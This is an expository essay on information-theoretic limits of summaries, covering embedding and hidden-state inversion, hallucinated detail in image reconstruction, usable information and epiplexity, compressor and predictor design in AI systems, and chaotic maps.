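*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that short texts can often be recovered from their embeddings. The method starts with a model that guesses a text from its embedding. The embedding system then converts the guess into numbers, and a second model compares these with the target embedding and revises the guess. The comparison and revision are repeated several times. In the strongest setting, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

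Recovering short texts from embeddings is less surprising given the sizes involved. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 15 bits, so 32 tokens carry at most about 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits. This capacity doesn't guarantee that an embedding preserves the wording, but the results show that these embeddings usually did, so for most short texts the supposed summary was close to a one-to-one code.

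In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to two commercial embedding systems and an older open one. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 in each category, and ignored capitalisation when counting exact matches.

| Embedding system | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
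| text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

These rates are well below 92%, but Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed at most five rounds of correction, so they warn against a direct comparison. A failed reconstruction, like a failed probe, doesn't prove that the information is missing. Prior knowledge may have contributed to some of the successes, because many of the health questions followed patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a model can complete with less information from the embedding.

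Elaasar and Lopes also scored how similar each reconstruction was to the original in context. For ordinary prose, every average score was above 87 out of 100, even for the system with only 11% exact matches. A reconstruction can therefore be close in meaning and still have a wrong name or number. They did not measure how often that happened.

### Hidden states

A language model converts a prompt into *hidden states*, lists of numbers for each token at each layer of the network. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the hidden state at the last token of a prompt is different for every possible prompt. This is a stronger claim than Morris and colleagues had made about embeddings. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called *injective*, and each of its fibres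 has one member.

A toy model with one adjustable number, $w$, illustrates the main idea. Suppose it represents one prompt as $2+3w$ and another as $5+w$. The two representations are equal only if $w$ is exactly 1.5, and someone who picks $w$ at random from a continuous range has zero probability of picking that value. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, and much more complicated formulas, but the argument is similar:

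1. The difference between the states for two prompts is a very smooth function of the parameters. Mathematicians call functions of this kind *real-analytic*, and they are either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
2. For any two prompts, there is at least one choice of parameters that separates them, so the difference is not zero everywhere.
3. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. This is also true for all pairs of prompts together, because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.
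4. Training by ordinary gradient descent does not change this probability, because its steps can stretch and bend the space of parameters but cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any.

The claim covers only prompts made of tokens, and it requires the model's components to be smooth and its parameters to start from a continuous random distribution. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately build an exception, for example by giving two words the same embedding. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that typical models are invertible only when inputs are restricted to those they actually receive, because many of their internal operations merge different inputs. As in compressed sensing, whether only one source fits a summary depends on which sources are possible.

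The proof treats parameters and hidden states as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them, which makes some collisions unavoidable for long prompts. The last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the study, contains 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can form at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different states. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are about $2^{67{,}900}$ possible prompts of 4,000 tokens, and the model accepts prompts over 30 times as long. Since there are more possible prompts than states, some different prompts must share a final state. However, there are so many states that two prompts people actually write are very unlikely to share one.

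Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions, meaning no two prompts with the same state. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. A blogger who reviewed the paper in a post with the same title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, accepts the theorem but considers these tests a "sanity check". The second test was exhaustive only for continuations of those 10 prompts, and the threshold for counting two states as equal was somewhat arbitrary.

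Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or when he rounded the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a small number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had seen none with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the model's parameters, so the hidden states could still take finely spaced values. Rounding the states themselves, as von Strauss did, can make two neighbouring states identical.

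Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts in practice with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the hidden states at every position. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries possible tokens until one produces a matching state, then repeats this for each later token. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. But the states for 20 tokens in this model contain 15,360 numbers, too many to count as a summary. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

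None of this applies to the text a model writes. Many prompts lead to the answer "yes", so someone who sees only that answer cannot recover the prompt. According to the blogger, thousands of people tried to disprove the theorem by posting ChatGPT screenshots, apparently because they thought it was about replies.

### Side information

*Side information* is knowledge about the source that the reader gets from somewhere other than the summary. Suppose a reader who knows the number of heads in three tosses also sees the first toss. The count alone leaves 1.19 bits of uncertainty about the sequence. Once the first toss is known, the other two are uncertain only if exactly one of them is heads, which happens half the time and leaves two possibilities, so the average uncertainty falls to 0.5 bits. Seeing the first toss removes 0.69 bits rather than 1 because the count had already provided 0.31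 bits of information about that toss.

Two pieces of evidence can settle a question together even if neither helps alone. If a fair coin is tossed twice, knowing the second result gives no information about the first, and neither does knowing whether the two results matched. Someone who knows both can work out the first result. Releasing two records together can therefore be risky even if neither reveals anything sensitive on its own.

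A summary can also direct the reader to the original. A note that the budget discussion starts 40 minutes into a recording contains almost nothing about the budget, but it lets anyone with the recording find the discussion and hear every word. If the recording is deleted, the note is useless.

Follow-up questions help if the person answering them knows more than the summary contains. Two people who have only the same summary may fill a gap with the same assumption, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

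### Reconstructions that invent detail

Prior knowledge can make a guess about a lost detail very likely to be right without making the detail recoverable. Suppose the first of three coins lands heads 90% of the time and the other two are fair. Given two heads in total, the probability that the first toss was heads is about 95%, but THH is still possible. The first toss is recoverable only if that coin always lands heads. The reader would answer "heads" in both cases, so nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is a guess.

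*PULSE* (2020) describes a system that turns a tiny photograph of a face into a detailed one. It searches the faces that an image-generating network can produce for one that matches the small photograph when shrunk. Enlarging a picture from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024 means filling in 4,096 pixels for every original one, and a vast number of faces shrink to nearly the same small picture. Soon after the system's release, users found that it turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. That face passed the system's test because it shrank to roughly the right pixels, but passing shows only that a face belongs to the fibre. Checking whether a guessed text matches the original's embedding is the same kind of test, but a match is much stronger evidence because so few texts fit.

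Medical scanners raise the same problem with more serious consequences. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures frequencies, and operators often measure only some of them to save time. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image with 65,536 pixels and 16,384 measurements. This leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without affecting any measurement. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the *kernel* of the measurement.

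Their main theorem also covers differences that the measurements barely register. Let $A$ be the measurement and $\Psi$ the reconstruction method. Suppose the method reconstructs two images, $x$ and $x'$, each with an error smaller than $\eta$, although their measurements $Ax$ and $Ax'$ are at most $\eta$ apart. If $d$ is the distance between images, then

$$d\big(\Psi(Ax),\Psi(Ax')\big)>d(x,x')-2\eta$$

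because each reconstruction is within $\eta$ of its own image. A change of at most $\eta$ in the measurements therefore moves the reconstruction nearly all the way from one image to the other. If $x$ is a healthy brain and $x'$ is the same brain with a tumour, a little noise can make the method add a tumour to the healthy brain or remove the tumour from the other. Gottschling and colleagues prove that this happens for a whole range of small disturbances, so under common types of random noise it has a probability above zero.

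One demonstration used a tumour whose effect on the measurements was about 72 times smaller than its effect on the image. Researchers trained a neural network to reconstruct the brain well both with and without the tumour, then found small disturbances that made the network add or remove it. A method based on sparsity was more stable, but it left the tumour out even when the brain had one. Neither method could reliably determine whether there was a tumour, because the measurements contained so little evidence about it.

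The conditions that guarantee recovery in compressed sensing require any two different permitted signals to produce clearly different measurements. Images of real brains may not meet these conditions. In *The Troublesome Kernel*, published in *SIAM Review*, Gottschling and colleagues also show that a method that reconstructs one image better than its measurements justify can wrongly transfer a detail from that image to another.

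### Why a good average score does not certify a detail

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, an AI method for reconstructing accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated scan sequences contained new artefacts. Without side information, a doctor could have mistaken new marks in two patients' temporal lobes for signs of disease. That information came from other scans in the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, which showed no lesions there.

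The two percentages are compatible because a small false detail barely affects the quality of the whole image. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a lesion covers 25 of 65,536 pixels, each 0.5 brighter than healthy tissue. A reconstruction that erases the lesion but gets every other pixel right has a root mean squared error, a standard measure of the typical error per pixel, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{25\times0.5^2}{65{,}536}}\approx0.01$$

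A reconstruction that shows the lesion clearly but makes every pixel 0.02 too bright has an error of 0.02. It scores worse than a reconstruction that misses the lesion but has a smaller error, although it is far more useful to a doctor. Iagaru and colleagues make the same criticism of this score and of structural similarity, another common measure of image quality.

Averaging over patients can hide the problem as well. If 1 patient in 100 has a lesion, a method that erases every lesion is still right about whether a lesion is present for 99% of patients. Judging how far to trust a reconstruction requires checking how often the lesions it shows are real and how often the method misses real ones. Even then, the result is only a probability, and it applies to patients like those tested.

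### Probabilities and bounds

A reader who cannot recover a detail may still give a probability for it, or limits that hold for every source that could have produced the summary. The probability depends on how likely each source was beforehand, while the limits require only a correct list of the possible sources.

Iagaru and colleagues calculate limits on the accuracy of reconstructed images. They use the *feasible set*, the fibre of a noisy measurement, which contains every realistic image that could have produced the measurements with a stated amount of noise. Let $D$ be the largest difference between any two images in the set. As with the estimates of the pupils' top mark, any single reconstruction is off by at least $D/2$ for one of those two images. A reconstruction from the feasible set is off by at most $D$. Their algorithms estimate $D$ from a sample of possible images, so the estimate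 depends on how well the sample covers them; a sample without any tumours, for instance, cannot show that the scan would miss one.

Other methods generate many images that fit the measurements and treat the places where the images differ as uncertain. Iagaru and colleagues warn that this can be misleading if the generator does not represent realistic images well. If it never produces a certain kind of lesion, none of its images will show one, so the method will treat the lesion's absence as certain even if the patient has one.

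Bounds are easier to see in a table of totals. Suppose that of 100 people, 70 have property A and 60 have property B, and someone asks how many have both. Let $x$ be that number. Then $70-x$ people have only A and $60-x$ have only B. The number with neither is

$$100-x-(70-x)-(60-x)=x-30$$

None of these numbers can be negative, so $x$ is at least 30 and at most 60. The two extremes are both possible:

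| | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 30 | 60 |
| Only A | 40 | 10 |
| Only B | 30 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 30 |

In general, if $a$ of $n$ people have A and $b$ have B, the number with both satisfies

$$\max(0,\,a+b-n)\le x\le\min(a,b)$$

Mathematicians call these limits the *Fréchet bounds*. No method can narrow them from the totals alone, because every whole number between them corresponds to a possible group of people.

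The totals are enough to answer some questions. At least 30 people have both properties, so A and B do sometimes occur together. The totals don't show whether a majority have both, because the number could be above or below 50. The safest single estimate is 45, because it cannot be wrong by more than 15.

Many people would instead answer 42, which is 60% of 70. This assumes that people with A are as likely as others to have B. If every way of distributing the properties is equally likely, given the totals, there is about a 95% chance that the overlap is between 38 and 46. This range is much narrower than 30 to 60 only because of the assumption. If A is owning a phone and B is having sent a text from one's own phone this week, everyone with B also has A, so the overlap is 60.

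A third total would determine how many people have both properties. If a record shows that 25 people have neither, then $x-30=25$, so $x=55$. This is within the bounds, as it must be, but well outside the range of 38 to 46.

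## What a larger model or more computing can change

A reader may fail to answer a question even when only one answer fits the summary, because finding it would take too long. A faster computer or a better method can fix this, but neither helps when several answers fit. The two failures can look the same from the outside. Encryption has examples of both.

### Two intercepted messages

RSA is an encryption method with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key for decrypting. In a toy version, the message is a whole number from 0 to 32. The sender cubes it, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. For the message 4, the cube is 64 and the remainder is 31, so the sender sends 31.

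Someone who intercepts the 31 and knows the public rule can cube every number from 0 to 32 and find that only 4 leaves a remainder of 31. The encrypted message therefore determines the original, even for a reader without the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, so trying every message is hopeless, and nobody has published a shortcut that would let an ordinary computer finish in a useful time.

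Now suppose the sender adds a secret random number from 0 to 32 to the message, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. The interceptor again sees 31. The message could be 4 with a secret number of 27, or 20 with a secret number of 11. Each message from 0 to 32 fits exactly one secret number, so all were equally likely to produce 31. The two-source argument therefore applies, so no amount of computing will help the interceptor.

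If all 33 messages are equally likely, the RSA message leaves zero bits missing and the other leaves about 5. A person who cannot decrypt anything learns nothing from either. Shannon's measures distinguish the two messages correctly, but they ignore the work of decryption, so they give an RSA message the same value as the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a measure that depends on what the reader can compute in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

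### Usable information

Xu and colleagues begin by choosing a class of readers, $\mathcal V$, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Each reader $f$ in the class gives a probability for every possible answer. The uncertainty that a summary $S$ leaves about a question $Q$ is the lowest average log loss within the class:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Q|S)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[S](Q)\big]$$

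Here $f[S](Q)$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer after seeing the summary, and "inf" stands for the lowest value that readers in the class can reach or approach. *Usable information* is the amount by which the summary reduces this loss, compared with having no summary, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(S\to Q)=H_{\mathcal V}(Q|\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Q|S)$$

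If the class contains every possible reader, these formulas give Shannon's conditional entropy and mutual information. Adding readers to a class can lower its best loss but never raise it. Xu and colleagues also require the class to include readers that ignore the summary, so that receiving a summary never raises the best loss.

Suppose the summary records all three results of three fair coin tosses, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd or even. The record determines the answer, so it carries 1 bit of information about it. But if the class consists of readers who can look at only one toss, the usable information is zero, because odd and even remain equally likely whichever toss they see.

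Now a helper counts the heads and writes a 1 in front of the record if the number is odd, or a 0 if it is even. A reader who looks at this digit is always right, so the usable information rises from zero to 1 bit.

The helper worked only from the record, so the data processing inequality fails for usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information through computation. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (*Data Checklist*, 2024) prefer to say that processing makes existing information more usable, and they point out that Shannon's inequality still holds. In the coin example, the Shannon information about the answer is 1 bit both before and after the helper's work. Similarly, decrypting an RSA message tells a reader with unlimited computing power nothing new, but lets an ordinary reader understand the text.

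Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information when the data are complicated. Zhang and colleagues train one model with the input and another without it, then compare their losses on new examples. They applied this to sentence pairs, where the task is to determine whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The T5-base model could use 0.969 bits from the full sentences and 0.289 bits from just the words the two sentences shared.

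A question with three possible answers has at most 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so up to 0.6 bits may have remained after T5-base read the full sentences. As with a failed probe, the estimate cannot show whether the sentences lacked the missing information or T5-base just had trouble using it. Training may also have failed to find the best version of the model.

### Three paradoxes and a measure of structure

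Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that ignoring how much computation is required leads to three apparent paradoxes, which are correct mathematical statements that seem to conflict with what people see when they train models.

1. **Fixed rules cannot add information.** Yet AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of chess and a method for learning from games against itself, reached superhuman strength, and storing what it learned takes megabytes.
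2. **The order of data does not matter.** By the chain rule, learning $X$ and then $Y$ gives as much information as learning $Y$ and then $X$. Yet language models predict English text better from left to right than in reverse. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding them from their product is hard.
3. **The best model of some data is the process that produced them.** This suggests that training can teach a model only what that process contained. Yet the author of a detective story can choose the murderer first and invent clues to fit, while a model that predicts the murderer's name has to reason from the clues.

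All three statements assume a reader with unlimited computing. To describe a limited reader, Finzi and colleagues consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit. They choose the one that minimises the length of the program plus the average loss that remains:

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of the chosen program, $|P^*|$, is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure a reader can learn within the time limit. The remaining loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how random the data still look. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any other. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 is low on both measures.

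A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million digits, the digits have at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, since anyone with unlimited time could try every seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that a reader with limited computing time faces nearly as much uncertainty as if every digit were a coin toss, and has almost no structure to learn. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved.

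One of their experiments uses *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They compared three rules, known by their numbers:

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
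|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fast, then complete | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

The first row determines the last under all three rules, so the Shannon conditional entropy of the last row given the first is zero. Poor predictions for rule 30 therefore came entirely from the difficulty of the calculation. Someone who looked only at the model's loss might have concluded that the first row lacked the information needed to predict the last.

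Epiplexity is a property of data for a reader with a given time limit, and high epiplexity does not mean that the structure in the data will be useful for any particular task. Finzi and colleagues still see two advantages over usable information, as defined by Xu and colleagues. Their approach measures what a model has learned as well as what it still cannot predict. They also object that the earlier definition limits the time a reader takes to answer but not the time it takes to find such a reader.

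If the class of readers contains every fast program and the sender always uses the same RSA key, one of those programs has the private key written into it. The lowest loss in the class is then zero, even though an interceptor has no practical way of finding that program. Averaging over many possible keys avoids this, because a program with one key built in would fail on messages that use the others. Finzi and colleagues instead count both training and using a network towards the time limit in their experimental estimates.

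### A floor for every reader

Processing can increase usable information, but it cannot push anyone's average log loss below Shannon's conditional entropy. Suppose a reader has the summary $s$. Let $p(q|s)$ be the true probability of each answer and $f(q|s)$ the probability that the reader gives it. The reader's expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_q p(q|s)\log_2\frac{1}{f(q|s)}=H(Q|S=s)+\sum_q p(q|s)\log_2\frac{p(q|s)}{f(q|s)}$$

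The first part is the uncertainty that the summary leaves. The second is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because $\ln x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$. Applying this with $x=f(q|s)/p(q|s)$ and adding up over the answers shows that minus the relative entropy is at most zero. Averaging over all summaries then gives, for every class of readers,

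$$H_{\mathcal V}(Q|S)\ \ge\ H(Q|S)$$

More computing, better training or a larger model can reduce the second part to zero, but the first part stays the same. Three readers who try to work out the first of three coin tosses from the number of heads illustrate this:

| What the reader uses | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit |
| Whether heads outnumbered tails | 0.81 bits |
| The exact number of heads | 0.69 bits |

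The last reader has reached the lowest possible log loss. As with the two biased coins, the exact count improves the stated probabilities but not the guesses, so a lower log loss does not necessarily mean more correct answers. The last two readers both reach the lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error.

Rewriting a summary before reading it doesn't lower the floor either. If $t(S)$ is a rewritten version, then

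$$H_{\mathcal V}(Q|t(S))\ \ge\ H(Q|t(S))\ \ge\ H(Q|S)$$

The second step is the ordinary data processing inequality. A helpful rewrite lets a weak reader get closer to the error floor of the original summary, as the helper's extra digit did for readers who could look at only one toss.

The floor concerns log loss. Usable information is less safe to compare with Shannon's measures, because it can exceed the entropy of what is being predicted. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and every reader in the class must either give each side a 50% probability or give one side 100%. Without a report of the toss, their lowest average loss is 1 bit, because giving 100% to the wrong side makes the loss infinite. An accurate report reduces the loss to zero, so it provides 1 bit of usable information. The toss has only 0.47 bits of Shannon entropy, and the extra 0.53 bits arise because no reader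 in the class can give heads a 90% probability.

Finzi and colleagues observed a floor directly in another experiment with rule 30. They used rows of 32 cells and only 4 steps, which their model could learn to calculate, but hid $h$ neighbouring cells of the first row. A cell's influence spreads at most one place in each direction per step, so the hidden cells can affect at most $h+8$ cells of the result. A model that treated all of them as coin tosses would lose up to $h+8$ bits.

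A better method is possible because the hidden cells have only $2^h$ settings. The model predicted the result one cell at a time and saw the correct value of each cell before predicting the next, so it could consider every setting and rule out those that disagreed with the cells already revealed. Extra computing removed the avoidable loss of up to 8 bits, leaving a loss of $h$ bits from uncertainty about the hidden cells. The computing required to reach that level grew exponentially with $h$.

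When the reader is a language model, $S$ must include whatever the model retained about the source from training. Larger models usually retain more of their training text, so one trained on a company's annual report may answer questions about it better than a summary alone allows.

### Where more computing helps most

Many AI systems use one model to condense documents and another to work from the result. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first model the *compressor* and the second the *predictor*, and investigates which of them it is better to enlarge. Its five datasets contain fictional patient records (LongHealth), company filings (FinanceBench), scientific papers, chatbot conversations and web pages. For most of the summaries, the compressor received a question and an instruction to keep only what was needed to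 answer it.

On LongHealth, summaries from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 were up to 4.6 times shorter than those from the 1.5-billion version and led to answers 1.6 times as accurate. Enlarging the predictor made less difference, and accuracy levelled off somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Going from 70 to 405 billion added 12% on LongHealth and only 1% on FinanceBench.

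He and colleagues estimate that the larger Qwen compressor needed only 1.3% more computation per summary, because it wrote much less. They based this on the number of tokens written, but a larger model also needs more computation to read a long record, so the full difference would be greater.

They also examined the compressors' mistakes. The summary gave a wrong answer to the question in 36% of them, contained no answer in 33%, and left out some of the necessary detail in 30%. One patient's record listed cancer that had spread to the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bones. The summary mentioned the brain and lymph nodes, then reduced the rest to "multiple metastases". Many lists of organs fit those words, so a larger predictor could not have recovered the right one.

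Another summary gave October 1995 as the date a patient's heart disease was first diagnosed, but the record showed a heart attack in 1989. The predictor repeated the wrong date. A stronger predictor might have given this claim less weight because the surrounding text described a kidney biopsy, but the summary did not contain the earlier date.

### Why the plateau is not a proof

In *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?*, an article about the study, He and colleagues distinguish information that the compressor lost from information that it kept but the predictor used badly. They say that no predictor, however large, can recover information the compressor left out. This is correct if the predictor has no other source of that information. It also fits the plateau, because a fixed set of summaries has a fixed Bayes error, so accuracy must eventually stop rising.

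But accuracy can also level off for reasons other than information missing from the summaries. He et al. give three possible reasons for the error that remains in their fitted curves: the larger predictors might share a weakness, the model that marked the answers might make mistakes, or the official answers might be wrong. They did not calculate the Bayes error of the summaries, so we cannot infer the theoretical limit from the height of the plateau. Testing the same predictors on the full documents would help, because compression could not cause a similar plateau there. The inequality is proven, so it would still hold if accuracy had kept rising up to 405 billion parameters.

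The 12% gain on LongHealth is evidence that the smaller predictor had not reached the limit. The summaries did not change, so the improvement had to come from better reading or more background knowledge. The patients are fictional, so the larger model is unlikely to have memorized their records, but it may have had more medical knowledge. The effect of size alone may be larger than 12%, because the 405-billion-parameter model was from Llama 3.1, an older version than the 70-billion-parameter model's Llama 3.3.

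Because reading skill also limits accuracy, a model can answer better from a summary than from the original text without violating the data processing inequality. On LongHealth, GPT-4o was 4 percentage points more accurate with summaries by compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters than with the full records. The records contained at least as much information about the answers, but the compressors had evidently made some of it easier for GPT-4o to use. On FinanceBench, GPT-4o was less accurate with the summaries, reaching 97% of its accuracy with the original text.

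He and colleagues propose choosing compressors by how much information their summaries carry about the documents. Their estimate compares how probable a summary is given its own document with how probable it is on average across all the documents in a sample. The result cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of documents. The LongHealth sample had 20, so the maximum is about 4.3 bits, just enough to identify which record a summary came from. A summary could therefore reach the maximum by giving the patient's name, even if it left out the diagnosis.

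The estimate is still useful for comparing compressors. On web pages, summaries with higher estimates generally led to better predictions, with a correlation of −0.84 between the estimate and *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error. But the estimate does not measure how many bits of a particular answer are missing, and that number sets the floor.

The plateau also applies to a predictor that receives one summary and cannot ask for more. When He and colleagues let a predictor send follow-up questions to a compressor that still had the record, a second round of questions produced more information, but a third added none. In a separate test where the systems searched the web and wrote research reports, larger predictors consistently did better. Those predictors also chose what to search for, so their skill affected which information the system collected.

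### Related tests from 2026

Most of the models that He and colleagues compared date from 2024. Two studies from 2026 test related claims with newer models or a wider range of sizes, but neither repeats the original comparison.

*When Less is More* (2026) argues that a larger compressor is not always better. Its compressors had 0.6 to 90 billion parameters. They converted text into short lists of numbers called *memory tokens*, from which a separate model tried to reconstruct the text. Some passages contained deliberate falsehoods, such as a statement that Einstein was born in France. Questions about these passages tested whether the system had preserved the text or replaced it with common knowledge.

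With one memory token for every 16 tokens of text, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen compressor preserved the altered facts 83% of the time, while a 32-billion-parameter one preserved them only 67% of the time. For Llama compressors, the rate fell from 82% at 3 billion parameters to 65% at 90 billion. Yet a standard word-overlap score stayed about the same for Qwen and rose for Llama. The larger compressors also led to more errors about relationships, such as who did what to whom.

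These results come from trained memory tokens, so they may not apply to written summaries. They also don't show whether the facts were missing from the tokens. The main tests used the same 8-billion-parameter model for every reconstruction, and it may have been worse at reading the larger compressors' tokens even if they still contained the facts.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested written summaries with more recent models. It used 300 sections of quarterly reports in which large American companies discuss their results. GPT-5.4-mini condensed each section to about 4% of its length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the outlook was positive, neutral or negative, once from the full section and once from the summary.

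On average, the judgment changed in 31.5% of cases. Some of this was random, because the judgment also changed 7.0% of the time when the same model reread the full section. The higher rate with the summary shows that the summary affected the decision. A change is not necessarily a mistake, though, because the original judgment was the model's own opinion and might have been wrong.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the cause. Caveats, comparisons and other facts that put the main results in context made up 25% of the facts in the original sections, but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding missing facts of this kind to summaries that had changed a judgment restored the original judgment in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of routine or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so the improvement did not come just from the extra text.

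Restoring facts made the summaries longer, but choosing facts better also helped under the original length limit. When Lee and colleagues asked the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, to keep the context needed to interpret each main point, the rate of changed judgments fell from 31.5% to 21.2%.

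## Why the limit does not depend on change over time

The limit on summaries applies even if nothing happens later. Someone who knows only that three coins on a table show two heads cannot tell HHT from THH, even if nobody touches the coins again. This limit is easy to confuse with two obstacles to prediction, both of which concern what happens later. In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting state grows until a forecast is useless. In a *computationally irreducible* system, the starting state determines the outcome, but the only way to find it is to work through roughly every step.

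### The doubling map

The *doubling map* is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It takes a number from 0 up to 1, doubles it and drops any whole part:

$$x\mapsto 2x \bmod 1$$

For example, 0.7 doubles to 1.4, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.4. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crosses the point. If the starting number is $0.d_1d_2d_3\ldots$, the number after $t$ steps is $0.d_{t+1}d_{t+2}\ldots$. If all starting numbers are equally likely, the digits behave like tosses of a fair coin.

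Suppose a reader knows only that the starting number begins 0.1011 in binary. The number could be anything from 0.6875 up to 0.75, so both 0.70 and 0.74 are possible. The first binary digit after the point is 1 if a number is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Path from 0.70 | Path from 0.74 | Gap | Leading digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
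| 2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0 and 1 |

The gap doubles at every step, which makes the map chaotic. At step 4 the reader can no longer predict the leading digit. That digit is the fifth digit of the starting number, which the reader did not know at step 0 either. In general, someone who knows only the first $k$ digits can predict the leading digit with certainty before step $k$ and can only guess it from then on. Rounding removed digit $k+1$ at the start, and the map determines only when that digit becomes the leading one.

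A rule that halves the number at each step isn't chaotic. The paths from 0.70 and 0.74 move closer together. After the first step the leading digit is always 0, so the reader can predict that digit at every later step, but she still can't work out the fifth digit of the starting number.

Chaos also doesn't stop someone who knows the starting number exactly from predicting the path. From 0.7, the doubling map gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, then repeats those four values, so step 1,000 gives 0.2. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram explains that sensitivity to small errors doesn't by itself make a system behave randomly. The path is only as random as the digits of the starting number. *Iterated Maps and the Chaos Phenomenon*, a section of the same book, compares a start at 1/2, which drops to 0 and stays there, with a start at π/4, whose digits look random. Someone who knows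 that the second path began at π/4 can still predict it by calculating as many digits as she needs.

When starting numbers are evenly spread, the first $k$ digits of the starting number give $k-t$ bits of information about the number at step $t$, and none from step $k$ onwards. *Information Flow through a Chaotic Channel* studies this decline for observations of limited precision. After a long time, an early observation gives no information about a later one, unless the system moves through a cycle whose branches the observer can tell apart.

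The doubling map also loses information about the past. It sends both 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.4 because it deletes the binary digit on which they differ. LibreTexts' *Characteristics of Chaos* describes this loss as forgetting. Each number is therefore a lossy summary of the one before it. Here a change over time produces the summary, but the reason nobody can undo it is still that two sources share it.

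### Repeated observation

The doubling that makes forecasts fail also moves the next digit of the starting number into the leading place at each step. A reader who looks at the leading digit at every step therefore sees the starting number's digits one after another, and after 20 looks she knows that number to within about one part in a million. This doesn't contradict the limit, because each look provides new evidence about the source. If the number never changed, she would learn nothing new by looking at its leading digit again.

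She learns mostly about the past. After 20 looks, she knows 20 digits of the starting number but only the leading digit of the current one, so she still has to guess what comes next.

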